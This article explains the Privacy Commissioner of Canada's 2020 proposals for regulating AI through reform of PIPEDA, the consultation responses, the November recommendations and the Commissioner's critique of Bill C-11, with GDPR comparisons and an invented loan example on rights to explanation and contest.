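# The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's 2020 proposals for regulating AI through privacy law

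## Canada's privacy law and the January 2020 consultation

In 2020 Daniel Therrien, then the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, proposed that Parliament regulate artificial intelligence by amending the country's privacy law for businesses. That law is the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA. The Commissioner heads the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC), which oversees both PIPEDA and the Privacy Act, the federal law for government institutions. The OPC put eleven proposals out for comment on January 28, 2020 and published its final recommendations that November. Companies would get more freedom to use personal data without consent. In return, people would get enforceable rights over automated decisions, and the regulator would get the power to inspect companies, issue orders and impose fines.

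### How PIPEDA worked in 2020

PIPEDA covers organizations that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of commercial activity, and it defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual. Its purpose clause includes both people's right of privacy and organizations' need to use information for purposes a reasonable person would find appropriate, without ranking one above the other.

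Most of the law's rules are in Schedule 1, which reproduces a 1996 national standard, the Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information. Its ten principles include accountability, consent, openness and individual access. Organizations must follow the schedule, except that clauses using the word "should" are only recommendations. For example, a company *shall* identify its purposes by the time it collects the data, but it only *should* specify them to the person at that point. The OPC had complained for some time that this mixture of duties and recommendations confused individuals, companies and courts.

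Three of the principles matter most for AI, and they depend on one another. A company must first identify why it wants the information, and it may then collect only what that purpose requires. It also needs the person's knowledge and consent. Consent is valid only if the person could reasonably be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to. If the company later wants to use the information for a new purpose, it generally has to ask for consent again.

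The law allows exceptions to consent only in specific cases, such as emergencies, debt collection and fraud investigations. The exception closest to AI development lets an organization use data for statistics or scholarly research. It applies only if the work is impossible without the data, consent is impracticable, and the organization keeps the data confidential and tells the Commissioner beforehand.

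The Commissioner was an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints and recommends remedies. The Commissioner could summon witnesses, compel documents and enter business premises, and had a year to report findings and recommendations. The recommendations were not binding. Cofone (2020), in *Policy Proposals for PIPEDA Reform to Address Artificial Intelligence Report*, which the OPC commissioned, pointed to Facebook as a company that had recently refused to comply. If a company ignored the report, the complainant (or the Commissioner, with the complainant's consent) could apply to the Federal Court, and only the court could order the company to change its practices or pay damages. From 2015 the Commissioner could also sign a compliance agreement with a company and ask the court to enforce it. Audits required reasonable grounds to believe that the company was already breaking the rules,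 so the Commissioner could not carry out spot checks.

### Why AI strained the law

In its *Consultation on the OPC's Proposals for ensuring appropriate regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), the OPC took the view that AI challenges all of PIPEDA's principles. For example, an online shop might collect purchase records to fill orders, then train a model on them two years later and find that they predict which customers are about to move house.

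The shop could not have named that purpose at the start, because nobody knew the pattern existed. It should have collected only what it needed to fill orders, but the model improves with more data. The customers never meaningfully agreed to the prediction, since neither they nor the shop could have described it. The shop could ask for their consent now, but the model has already used the data, and the next pattern would raise the same problem.

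How far this breaks the old principles is disputable, and the OPC's paper contained evidence on both sides. The claim that AI needs "broad and vast amounts of data" came from the Information Technology Association of Canada, an industry body with an obvious interest in the answer. The OPC countered it by citing the UK's data protection regulator, which held that developers can reduce the data they use even during training, because not every feature in a dataset will be relevant. The UK regulator also rejected the idea that collecting data can be justified because the data later proves useful.

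PIPEDA also had no specific rules for automated decisions. If a lender used an algorithm to reject a loan application, the applicant could ask to see their personal information but had no explicit right to learn how the algorithm had used it.

### The eleven proposals

The OPC drew many of its ideas from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It wanted Canada's Parliament to adopt the eleven proposals together, and several of them make little sense alone.

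- Scope (proposal 1): add a definition of AI to PIPEDA, so that some rules could apply to AI only. The OPC offered the OECD's definition as a candidate but also asked whether the law needed one at all, given that PIPEDA had so far avoided naming technologies.
- Human rights (proposal 2): found the law on privacy as a human right, and as a condition for exercising other rights, and read all its other provisions in that light.
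- Individual rights (proposals 3 and 4): let people object to automated decision-making, and give them an explanation of the reasoning behind automated processing and its consequences for them. The OPC said it would "possibly" also support making companies publish privacy impact assessments (documented analyses of a project's risks) and file their algorithms publicly, much as listed companies file with the US securities regulator.
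- Design and record-keeping (proposals 5, 9 and 10): require companies to build privacy and human rights into a system from the data-collection stage, to keep a trail of its data, processes and decisions, and to be able to prove compliance on request. Proposal 10 included inspections without a prior complaint and independent audits throughout a system's life, with possible penalties for auditors who negligently approved bad practices.
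- Data use and consent (proposals 6, 7 and 8): find a workable version of the rules on stating purposes and limiting collection, and allow some uses without consent. A company would first have to show that it had considered consent and found it impracticable, and to publish a privacy impact assessment. De-identified information, meaning data stripped of identifying details, would stay within the law under lighter rules, with penalties for negligent or malicious re-identification.
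- Enforcement (proposal 11): let the OPC issue binding orders and financial penalties itself. The paper noted that European regulators could fine a company up to 4% of its global turnover or 20 million euros, whichever was greater.

Proposal 7 takes away the individual's chance to refuse, so someone else has to check what the company does with the data. The OPC therefore made any new exception to consent conditional on stronger enforcement powers.

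### Article 22 of the GDPR

Proposal 3 drew on two articles of the GDPR. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person reach a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. Even under an exception, the decision may not be based on especially sensitive categories of data unless further conditions are met.

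If a lender's software rejects a mortgage application and no employee looks at it, Article 22 applies. The rejection is allowed if the lender can show that automation was necessary for the contract, but the applicant can insist on a human review. If an employee sees the software's score and then rejects the application, it is less clear whether the decision is still "solely" automated. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains automated processing as processing "without human intervention". On that reading, a company can avoid the article by adding a person at the final step, and the main question becomes whether that person does anything useful.

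Article 21 lets people object to processing that a company justifies by its own "legitimate interests" or by a public task. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue, and it must always stop if the processing is for direct marketing. The OPC likened its proposed right to the existing right to withdraw consent under PIPEDA. Kak and Richardson (2020), in *The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation*, a submission from the AI Now Institute at New York University, pointed out that Article 21 exists because European companies can process data without consent, while PIPEDA had no equivalent grounds. People who had consented under PIPEDA could already stop the processing by withdrawing consent, so a right to object would add much only if proposal 7 also passed.

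They also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, whereas the OPC had described it as a right. A prohibition binds the company even if no one complains, so it also protects people who would not know about a right or use it.

(The text described here is the 2016 original. In October 2026 EU governments agreed on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR, as reported by White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.)

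### The responses

Comments closed on March 13, 2020. The OPC received 86 submissions and held meetings in Montreal and Toronto, according to its November document, *A Regulatory Framework for AI* (2020). Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, found 74% support for binding orders and financial penalties and 67% for traceability. Most respondents opposed defining AI in the statute. A majority favoured more flexibility for de-identified data, with strong support from the private sector and some opposition from civil society, non-profits and academia.

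These figures show that stronger enforcement had support well beyond a fringe of the people following the issue, but they don't measure public opinion. The respondents were self-selected, and people who write to a privacy regulator about statutory reform tend to have a professional stake in it. The numbers are also small, since 74% is about 64 submissions if the base was all 86.

The two sides were surprisingly close on how to define AI. Max Jarvie observed in BLG's *Comments on the OPC Consultation on Artificial Intelligence*, a law-firm bulletin, that the OECD definition would catch spam filters. The Canadian Technology Law Association's *Can-Tech Submission to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2020) urged the OPC to decide which harmful activities it wanted to prevent before choosing a technology to regulate. Kak and Richardson, who wanted much stricter rules than the lawyers did,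 also thought any definition should focus on a system's effects rather than its technical workings. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) suggested keeping the statute technology-neutral and putting technology-specific rules in binding regulations or a code of practice.

Can-Tech disagreed with Kak and Richardson about how to treat decisions that involve a human. Can-Tech would accept a right to appeal decisions made solely by AI, above some threshold of impact, but not where meaningful human intervention was already part of the process. It added that human decisions have biases too, possibly worse ones. Kak and Richardson thought rules should not depend on whether a decision was automated or assisted. They cited experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people using algorithmic predictions often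 could not tell good ones from bad and responded to them in biased ways. If that holds generally, the presence of a human reviewer is weak evidence that a decision has been checked. Can-Tech's position therefore depends heavily on what counts as "meaningful" intervention, and its submission did not offer a test for that. ICTC (2020), a technology-sector council that otherwise warned against overregulation, also wanted its proposed disclosure rules to cover "semi-automated" decisions.

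Explanations drew technical as well as commercial objections. Jarvie argued that a step-by-step trace of a deep neural network, even if someone could extract it, would be no more comprehensible to a customer than to the network's designers. Can-Tech went further and argued that explanation becomes nearly impossible as accuracy rises, though it supported this with a chart from a blog post. It suggested that explanations scale with the decision's impact, from a general account of the system on a web page for low-impact decisions to reasons for the particular outcome for high-impact ones. Kak and Richardson instead listed what every explanation should contain, including the types of data and factors involved, a legible description of the method, and how staff use the output. Much of that is possible without examining the network's inner workings, so the two positions were closer than they look.

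Can-Tech and Kak and Richardson disagreed widely on consent. Can-Tech wanted a broad "legitimate interests" ground like the GDPR's, without the OPC's preconditions, which it called burdens that Europe does not impose. Kak and Richardson wanted consent to remain central and feared that companies would use new grounds to avoid it. They described the European ground as available only where consent cannot be meaningful. Can-Tech's reading was better, because the provision quoted in the OPC's paper requires weighing the company's interests against the individual's, whether or not consent was possible. But Kak and Richardson had a good example of what the older principles can do. Sweden's data protection authority had ruled against the use of facial recognition on schoolchildren because registering attendance did not justify collecting that kind of data. Requiring companies to collect no more than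 they need can stop a system from being built, which is a large part of why industry wanted the requirement loosened.

The lawyers doubted that the OPC had the expertise for proactive inspections and thought any new powers belonged in a wider debate about PIPEDA. Kak and Richardson supported orders and fines, and also wanted individuals to be able to sue, as they can under an Illinois biometric data law that does not require plaintiffs to prove actual harm. They acknowledged that lawsuits cost money and that the people most exposed to bad systems are often the least able to sue, so they proposed public funding for poor plaintiffs.

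Can-Tech argued that the right to object would require companies to build and maintain a second, human process for the few customers who might ask for it. Kak and Richardson doubted that the right would help those customers much, since someone who opts out of automated processing may lose the service. By November, the OPC had shifted its emphasis to a right to contest a decision after it was made.

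## What the Commissioner recommended in November 2020

The OPC published its recommendations on November 12, 2020, with the report it had commissioned from Ignacio Cofone. The recommendations kept most of the January proposals in some form. Companies would get three new exceptions to consent, provided that Parliament also based the law on privacy as a human right, gave people two new rights over automated decisions and strengthened the regulator. In the OPC's news release that day, *Commissioner issues proposals on regulating artificial intelligence* (2020), Therrien argued that a rights-based approach "will support innovation".

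The OPC wrote that privacy protection "cannot hinge on consent alone", only two years after it had published guidelines meant to strengthen consent. It argued that people can't make real choices about policies they can't understand, and that companies can use a signed consent form to justify plainly unreasonable practices. It also thought that a refusal to consent could block uses of data that would benefit society.

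### Three exceptions to consent

The research exception would let a company reuse de-identified records for its own research and statistics without consent. The usual duties to state a purpose and limit collection would not apply. The OPC had AI training in mind, since training relies on statistical methods.

The compatible-purposes exception would allow a new use of personal information if that use had a "direct and relevant" connection to the original purpose. The OPC borrowed this threshold from Quebec's Bill 64 because it had sometimes seen the Privacy Act's vaguer version interpreted too broadly.

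The exception for legitimate commercial interests was the broadest. The OPC reasoned that no statute can list every future use of data, and that without a general clause companies would interpret "implied consent" so broadly that it became meaningless. Consent would remain the default, and companies would have to de-identify the data where they could.

The online shop in the earlier example has a model that learns from past orders which customers are about to move house. The shop could train the model under the research exception if it de-identified the orders first. But to use the prediction on a particular customer, it needs to know who the customer is. Moving house has no obvious connection to filling an order, so the shop would probably have to rely on its legitimate commercial interests.

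Each exception came with two conditions. The company would have to complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA) and drop the project if it could not reduce the risks enough. It would also have to apply a three-part test similar to the GDPR's: what the purpose is, whether the use is necessary and proportionate, and whether the person's interests and fundamental rights override that purpose. The shop might pass the test if it sent customers a discount on packing boxes but fail if it sold the predictions to landlords.

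The proposal's weak point is that companies would judge for themselves whether they pass the test. In January the OPC had wanted companies to show that consent was impracticable and to publish the PIA before using an exception. The November paper includes neither condition, so customers would have no assessment to read, and an overly generous one would stand until the regulator asked to see it.

Cofone had recommended versions of the first two exceptions but not the commercial one. He proposed an exception for the public good, limited to de-identified data and to activity "beneficial to society and not simply of individual or commercial interest or profit". His example was companies working with governments on COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. The shop's advertising could qualify under the OPC's version but not under Cofone's. The OPC defended its wording by arguing that commercial and social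 interests overlap, and that a public benefit can count in the company's favour when interests are balanced. That is true of some projects, but it doesn't explain why purely commercial ones need an exception too. The OPC's other argument, that nobody can predict which uses will turn out to be reasonable, is a better defence of the broad clause.

Cofone would have let companies share de-identified data with outsiders under contracts that forbade re-identification, whereas the OPC limited its research exception to internal use. Both wanted fines for re-identification, and both wanted privacy law to cover de-identified data. Cofone supported covering it partly because a model trained on de-identified records can still harm groups, disadvantaging people of a certain gender or political preference without anyone learning their names.

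### Privacy as a human right, and inferred information

Cofone wanted PIPEDA to make clear that privacy carries more weight than commercial interests but is not absolute. He recommended saying so in both a new preamble and the purpose clause, because the purpose clause is binding and later compilations of a statute sometimes omit its preamble. He also recommended repealing Schedule 1, which mixes "shall" and "should", and rewriting its principles as rights and obligations.

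A rights-based law would matter most in close cases under the three-part test. If the shop's profit and the customer's privacy seem evenly matched, such a law gives the regulator a reason to decide for the customer.

The OPC also wanted the definition of personal information to include inferences explicitly. This was partly a clarification, since the OPC had already treated credit scores as personal information, but it would establish that the customer can ask the shop for its prediction as well as the order history. Cofone added an explicit right to correct inaccurate inferences. That right is harder to apply to a prediction than to a fact such as an address, because a 70% chance of moving house isn't false just because the customer stays put. In practice, the customer would usually have to challenge the facts the prediction was based on.

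### Why the OPC dropped both "AI" and "solely"

The OPC gave up on defining AI and proposed to define automated decision-making instead. PIPEDA had lasted twenty years partly because it didn't name technologies, and Cofone expected its replacement to last for decades too. The OPC also proposed to give people the right to a meaningful explanation of an automated decision and the right to contest it. People would exercise both rights on request, and companies would have to tell them that the rights existed.

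The OPC's definition of automated decision-making would leave out the word "solely", which limits Article 22 of the GDPR. The OPC thought the word made the protection too narrow and encouraged companies to avoid it by adding a token human. Cofone went further and wrote that no decision is purely automated. He suggested that OPC guidelines cover any decision in which a machine-learning algorithm suggests an outcome or narrows the options. In *Artificial intelligence soon to be regulated in Canada?*, Laberge and Lavallée (2021) told their law firm's clients that the new rights would therefore apply to systems that only assist a human decision-maker, and advised developers to plan for this immediately.

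The OPC's paper did not include Article 22's requirement that a decision have significant effects, so its broad definition, read literally, could entitle someone to an explanation of why a shop's website showed them one pair of shoes before another. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Canada*, a commentary written just after the recommendations came out, objected that they were not risk-based and argued that low-risk uses should need few controls or none. The objection is unfair to the consent exceptions, which require a risk assessment each time, but right about the automated-decision rights. Requiring significant effects would have fixed this problem without bringing back the word "solely".

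### A hypothetical loan

An invented case illustrates the difference that "solely" makes. A woman asks her bank for a $20,000 loan. The bank's model puts her risk of default at 31%, above the bank's limit of 20%, and recommends refusal. A clerk opens the file and approves the refusal in under a minute. Neither the clerk nor the applicant knows that the model counted a credit card payment missed by someone else with the same name.

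Under a "solely automated" rule, the bank can reply that a clerk made the decision. If that defence succeeds, she has no right under Article 22 to put her side to another person or contest the refusal, and no right to learn the logic behind it. She can still ask for her personal data and have mistakes corrected. She may find the missed payment that way, but the bank would not have to tell her that it mattered or reconsider the loan. She could argue that the clerk's role was only a token one, which should not defeat the rule, but the bank holds all the evidence about how its clerks work.

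Under the OPC's rule, the clerk's role makes no difference. The bank would have to tell her that it used automated decision-making and that she had rights. If she asked, it would have to explain the refusal, for instance that the model predicted too high a risk of default, largely because of the missed payment. She could have the record corrected and then ask a person at the bank to review the decision, but she could not demand the loan. If the bank ignored her, she could complain to a regulator that could order it to comply.

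European law has since moved some way towards the OPC's position. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, heard the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and pointed out that lenders made the actual decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that if only the lender's decision counted, the agency would owe her no explanation, and the lender generally could not give one because it did not have the information.

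That ruling closes much of the loophole where an outside agency does the scoring. It's less clear that the ruling helps the applicant in the invented case, because the bank runs its own model and the court's reasoning relied on there being three parties. The OPC's definition would cover both situations without a court having to ask how strongly anyone relied on the score.

### What an explanation would contain

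The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada suggested using Cofone's definition of a meaningful explanation. Under this definition, an explanation must let people understand the "nature and elements" of the decision about them, or the rules behind the processing and the decision's main features. Cofone wrote the definition to satisfy both sides of an academic debate over whether explanations should be about the decision or the technology.

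Because of the "or", a bank could comply by telling the applicant how its model weighs income and repayment history in general, without mentioning the missed payment. Elsewhere in its paper, the OPC wrote that organizations should be able to explain the reasoning for the *particular* decision. That purpose was less clear in the proposed wording, which a company looking for the cheapest way to comply would follow.

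Cofone answered the black-box objection by arguing that some explanation is always possible. Even with the deep-learning models that are hardest to interpret, he wrote, a company can present the input data, the training data, the model and, if intellectual property law doesn't protect it, the code. Of these, only the input data would be much use to the loan applicant, since she could spot the payment that isn't hers. The training data would be a huge table of other people's finances, which raises a privacy problem. The model would be a very long list of numbers. BLG had already made this point in its response to the January consultation.

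The CJEU later reached a similar view. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, rated her creditworthiness as too low. The company told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and according to the Austrian court, the information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by that court thought she should get the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The CJEU disagreed about the formula. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, but that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), one suitable method could be to tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

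Cofone would probably agree, because he also required explanations to be understandable and detailed enough to let people contest a decision. His list shows that a company always has something to disclose. Whether the disclosure can meet his own standard is a harder question, and recent research on credit decisions is not very encouraging:

- Telling people what would have changed the result can mislead them. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), an applicant assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model, it may not.
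- In the user study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who saw this kind of explanation for loan decisions understood it less well than people who saw which features had counted.
- Lists of the most influential factors can give applicants "reasons without recourse", as *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) puts it. The factors did affect the score, but changing them would not get the person the loan.
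- Experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) assessed a common method, SHAP, which gives each factor a share of the score. They split about evenly on whether it was clear and on whether it would help someone contest a decision, and most thought it inadequate for checking that the decision was lawful and fair.

Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that applicants need both a technical account of how the model reached its result and a justification grounded in legal and social norms. In the loan example, the bank would have to defend its use of a particular factor as a proper reason to refuse credit. The OPC's definition did not clearly require this.

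So the black-box objection is weak against a modest right to an explanation. A bank can always tell an applicant what data it used and can usually name the factors that counted most, which is enough to catch an incorrect record. The objection is stronger against a right to a full and faithful account of why a complex model scored one person as it did.

The OPC was firmer about trade secrets. Companies might need to be careful about what they revealed, but they could not use secrecy to refuse an explanation altogether. Cofone thought companies could describe how a system reached a particular decision without exposing its internal structure, and that sealed filings could protect anything more sensitive. Neither document specified who would settle disagreements between the applicant and the company. The CJEU's 2025 ruling provides a procedure for such disputes. The company gives the disputed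 information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

### From a right to object to a right to contest

The January paper had proposed a right to refuse automated decisions. Cofone reported feedback that such a right was not always technically possible or appropriate without large compliance costs. A right to contest costs less, since the company needs a person only for the decisions that people dispute. The OPC added that refusal is all-or-nothing. The loan applicant probably loses any chance of the loan if she withdraws her consent, but she can contest the decision and stay in the process.

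That is a good reason to add a right to contest, but a weaker reason to leave out a right to object. The new exceptions would let companies use data without consent, which is when the GDPR's right to object is meant to apply. The OPC mentioned a right to object only in passing, as working like withdrawal of consent. Cofone recommended one for the collection and use of data, mainly to cover inferences, but subject to the same exceptions as consent. Under either version, the shop's customer might be unable to stop the shop from predicting a house move.

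The effectiveness of the right to contest also depends on who reviews the decision. Cofone described it as a human taking "a second look", and the OPC's version would let people express their point of view to a "human intervener". Neither specified that the reviewer must be someone other than the original clerk or have the authority to overrule the model. Green and Chen's experiments on people using algorithmic predictions suggest that a second look may not change much if the reviewer sees the same score. It should work better when the applicant brings new facts, such as proof that the missed payment was not hers.

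### Making companies prove it

The OPC expected few people to complain about practices they had never heard of, so it did not want enforcement to depend on complaints. Companies would have to be able to prove compliance for all their uses of personal information.

Companies would have to design their systems to protect privacy and human rights, taking "appropriate technical and organizational measures" before and during every phase of collection and processing. The OPC left the details to regulations or guidance. Cofone proposed a risk-utility standard, under which precautions must be proportionate to the expected risk. A system would fail if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable harm and not using that design made the system unreasonably risky. For example, a lender's model might use postal codes, which are often associated with race. Keeping them would probably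 fail the test if removing them would make refusals much less discriminatory and barely affect accuracy. Their removal would be harder to require if it made predictions much worse. Cofone also wanted the design rule to ban deceptive interfaces, which the OPC's paper did not mention.

For traceability, companies would log how they collected and used personal information. The January version had also covered algorithms and the decisions made while building a system. The November log would record that the missed payment went into the model, but not necessarily how much it counted.

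The OPC would then be able to inspect a company without a complaint or an open investigation. It already had this power over federal institutions, and it pointed out that food safety and employment standards inspectors work the same way. If it found violations, it could issue binding orders and fines. The OPC wanted fines in proportion to what a company could gain by ignoring the law, so that they would not become a cost of doing business. It did not name an amount, but Cofone recommended fines of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with no minimum. The percentage would set the maximum for companies with turnover above $500 million. He also recommended review by the Federal Court of Appeal.

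Cofone wanted to exempt small, low-risk businesses from active record-keeping and privacy impact assessments. To qualify, a business would need less than $25 million in annual revenue and data on fewer than 50,000 people or devices a year, among other conditions. The OPC's paper had no such exemption.

The most important difference between the two documents was that Cofone recommended letting people sue companies directly, without waiting for an OPC investigation, and the OPC's November recommendations did not. The OPC had supported private lawsuits in earlier annual reports. Cofone proposed damages of perhaps $100 to $10,000 per breach. He admitted that such sums would often be too small to justify a case, but thought they could matter in class actions. To limit the cost to business, he suggested giving companies thirty days to fix a problem before they could be sued and making plaintiffs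 pay the other side's legal fees for frivolous claims. Cofone, Qarri and Wiener (2021), in *Updating Canada's Privacy Act for Artificial Intelligence*, also argued for private lawsuits under the public-sector law, where even a successful complaint to the OPC leaves the victim without compensation.

The omission of lawsuits matters more because the OPC had also dropped two of its January proposals, public filings for algorithms and compulsory third-party audits. Cofone had advised against both. He thought filings would be costly and unnecessary for protecting individuals, and that auditors might end up "rubber-stamping" whatever companies did. But he meant lawsuits to provide part of the oversight instead. A company could skip precautions to save money, but it would be liable if someone was harmed. Without audits or lawsuits, nearly all the checking would fall to the OPC's own inspectors,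 and Cofone had already warned that the office's resources were too limited for that.

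## Why the Commissioner opposed Bill C-11 as drafted

The government introduced Bill C-11 on November 17, 2020, five days after the OPC published its recommendations. The bill would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) and created a tribunal to hear appeals from the Commissioner's decisions. In *Legislative Summary of Bill C-11*, a neutral guide for parliamentarians, Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2020) called the bill the first full reform of the law since 2000 and traced it to consultations that began in 2018.

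The bill did several things the OPC had wanted. It rewrote Schedule 1 as ordinary legal duties, let the Commissioner issue binding orders and gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Companies could face penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, and criminal fines of up to $25 million or 5%, whichever was higher in each case.

In his first response, the *Statement from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada following the tabling of Bill C-11* (November 19, 2020), Therrien welcomed the bill's clearer text, order-making powers and new transparency rules for AI. But he doubted that a tribunal would give people quick remedies, and he objected that the bill allowed new commercial uses of data without making them conditional on respect for privacy rights.

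By spring, Therrien had become more critical of the bill. In a submission to the House of Commons ethics committee on May 11, 2021, he called it "a step back overall" from the existing law (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2021). He thought Parliament could still turn it into a strong law, but only with major amendments. The submission made some 60 recommendations, according to that day's news release (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2021).

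### What Therrien approved

The bill regulated "automated decision systems" and did not define AI. Its definition of these systems included technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, so the law would still have covered the refusal in the loan example, even with a clerk involved. Both choices matched the OPC's November paper.

Therrien also supported the bill's treatment of de-identified data. The bill would have let a company de-identify personal information without consent and use it for internal research and development, so the online shop could have trained its model on past orders. He asked only that Parliament state explicitly that the CPPA applied to such data, because some people had argued that it didn't (recommendation 17).

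Privacy lawyers disliked this part of the bill more than the Commissioner did. The Canadian Bar Association's privacy section argued in *Digital Charter Implementation Act* (2021) that the definition of "de-identify" also caught data that could not identify anyone. Read literally, the definition would stop a company from disclosing that 40% of shoppers buy ten or more items a year. Parliament could have avoided this absurd result by exempting truly anonymous data while still covering data that someone might trace back to a person.

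Therrien also accepted several of the new exceptions to consent. One would have let companies give de-identified data to hospitals, universities and other public bodies for "socially beneficial purposes". He wanted written agreements that forbade re-identification, and he borrowed Cofone's wording to exclude purposes that were simply commercial (recommendation 15).

### Explanations without a right to contest

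Under section 63(3), a company that had used an automated system to make a prediction, recommendation or decision about someone would have to explain, on request, the result and how it had obtained the personal information involved. The OPC thought people would learn what the decision was and where the data came from, but not how the data related to the decision, or even which data were relevant.

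A bank could have adopted this narrow reading and told the loan applicant only that its model had predicted a default using data from a credit agency. A court might well have held that explaining a decision includes giving reasons for it, but she would have had to go to court to learn that a missed payment had counted against her.

Recommendation 27 would have required an explanation that let people understand the nature of the decision and the relevant personal information behind it, as well as the rules of the processing and the decision's main characteristics. The November definition had joined these two parts with "or", which would have allowed an explanation to cover only one of them.

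The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC) proposed a limited exception for trade secrets. If they prevented a full explanation, the company would still have to disclose at least the type of personal information it used, why that information was relevant and its likely impact on the person. For example, a bank could comply by telling an applicant that it had used her repayment history, that missed payments predict default and that a poor history lowers her chances of approval. This might prompt her to check her credit record, but the bank would not have to point her to any incorrect entry. The OPC adapted this minimum from suggestions by the UK regulator. It did not propose that anyone check a company's claim that a fuller answer would expose a trade secret.

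Industry had the opposite complaint about section 63(3). The Business Council of Canada called the duties "unduly broad" in *Developing a digital economy with a strong foundation of trust and confidence* and feared that they would force companies to reveal proprietary information. It noted that the GDPR's rules cover only solely automated decisions with significant effects. The Canadian bill did cover more decisions, but the council did not mention that the GDPR gives people more power over the decisions it covers, because they can contest them.

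The bill contained no right to contest, and recommendation 28 would have added one. The OPC wanted this right to apply whether the company had relied on consent or on an exception, and to exist alongside the right to withdraw consent. The Bar Association's section was "generally supportive" of the bill but wrote that the bill's rights did not help people who believed a system had treated them unfairly, because "there is no mechanism to challenge the result."

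The lawyers instead wanted a separate law on automated decisions or, failing that, a narrower CPPA, limited to systems that replace human judgment and to decisions with a material impact or a risk of significant harm. Limiting the law to decisions with serious effects makes sense. The bill already required "significant impacts" before a company had to publish a general account of its systems, but section 63(3) had no such threshold, so it could have covered the order in which a website displays shoes. Limiting the law to systems that replace human judgment, however, would again have let companies avoid the rules by having a clerk nominally approve each decision.

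### Inferred information

The OPC repeated its November request that the definition of personal information expressly include inferences (recommendation 7). California's privacy law already did this, but some companies still argued that an inference was their own product, made with their own methods, and did not belong to the person it described.

Bill C-11's new right to have data deleted and its right to move data to another company covered only information that the company had collected *from* the individual. An online shop's customer could therefore have had her order history deleted, but not the shop's prediction that she was about to move house. The Commissioner's Recommendations 29 and 31 would have extended both rights to all personal information about her.

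### Proving compliance before something goes wrong

Therrien accepted that companies should be able to do more without consent, but expected them to take on more responsibility in return. Section 9 required each company to have a privacy management program, consisting of the policies and procedures it had put in place to meet its obligations. The OPC objected that this definition covered whatever a company chose to do, and wanted the section to require a program that *ensures* compliance (recommendation 20). In its experience, some companies "paper over" their duties with policies that nobody follows.

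Recommendation 21 would have required companies to keep records of what they had done, including a log of the personal information used in automated decisions. Recommendation 22 would have required privacy by design, and privacy impact assessments for high-risk activities. The OPC thought requiring assessments for everything would overburden small businesses, and it wanted record-keeping to depend on a company's size and risks. This moved the OPC closer to the position of Cofone, who had proposed exempting small, low-risk businesses.

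Records are of limited use if the regulator can't act on them. Section 10 let the Commissioner ask to see a company's privacy program, but section 110 barred him from using what he found there as grounds for a complaint or an audit. Audits still required reasonable grounds, as under PIPEDA. In the second-reading debate, recorded in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #35 of the 43rd Parliament, 2nd session*, Liberal MP Majid Jowhari defended the arrangement as giving companies a "safe space" to get advice and fix problems early.

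The OPC replied that it already ran a voluntary advice service without such a guarantee. The service's terms allowed the OPC to refer a company for investigation if it found wilful, serious or systemic violations, but it had never needed to. This is decent evidence that companies will seek advice without complete immunity, but weaker evidence about section 10, because companies that volunteer for a review probably have less to hide than those the Commissioner would choose.

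### Consent and the exceptions to it

Bains told the House of Commons (2020) that the bill would replace the 30-page legal document that no one reads with specific information in plain language. Companies would have to describe, among other things, their purposes and the reasonably foreseeable consequences. Therrien argued that the bill would give people less control than PIPEDA did, because it dropped the requirement that people could reasonably be expected to *understand* what they were agreeing to. It also dropped the rule that purposes be "explicitly specified", so a company might ask for consent to something as vague as "improving your consumer experience". The first omission matters less than he suggested, since a clear description of consequences should help people understand them. The second is more serious, because nobody can describe the consequences of such a vague purpose.

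Of the new exceptions, he objected most strongly to section 18(2)(e). It would have let a company collect and use personal information without a person's knowledge or consent if asking would be impracticable because the company had no direct relationship with that person. Bains had defended the business exceptions with the example of a shop that passes a customer's address to a delivery company. That example doesn't justify section 18(2)(e), because the customer has asked for the delivery and other provisions covered it.

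The OPC's own January 2020 proposals would have required companies to show that obtaining consent was impracticable before relying on an exception, but this was one of several conditions. Under section 18(2)(e) of the bill, impracticability was the main justification. The OPC objected that the bill would let companies act without consent merely because obtaining it was inconvenient, with no benefit to offset the loss of consent.

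The section did require that a reasonable person would expect the collection or use, and it banned the company from acting to influence the person's behaviour or decisions. The ban on influence would have stopped the shop from using this exception to send discounts to customers it expected to move. The OPC's own exception for commercial interests might have allowed those discounts.

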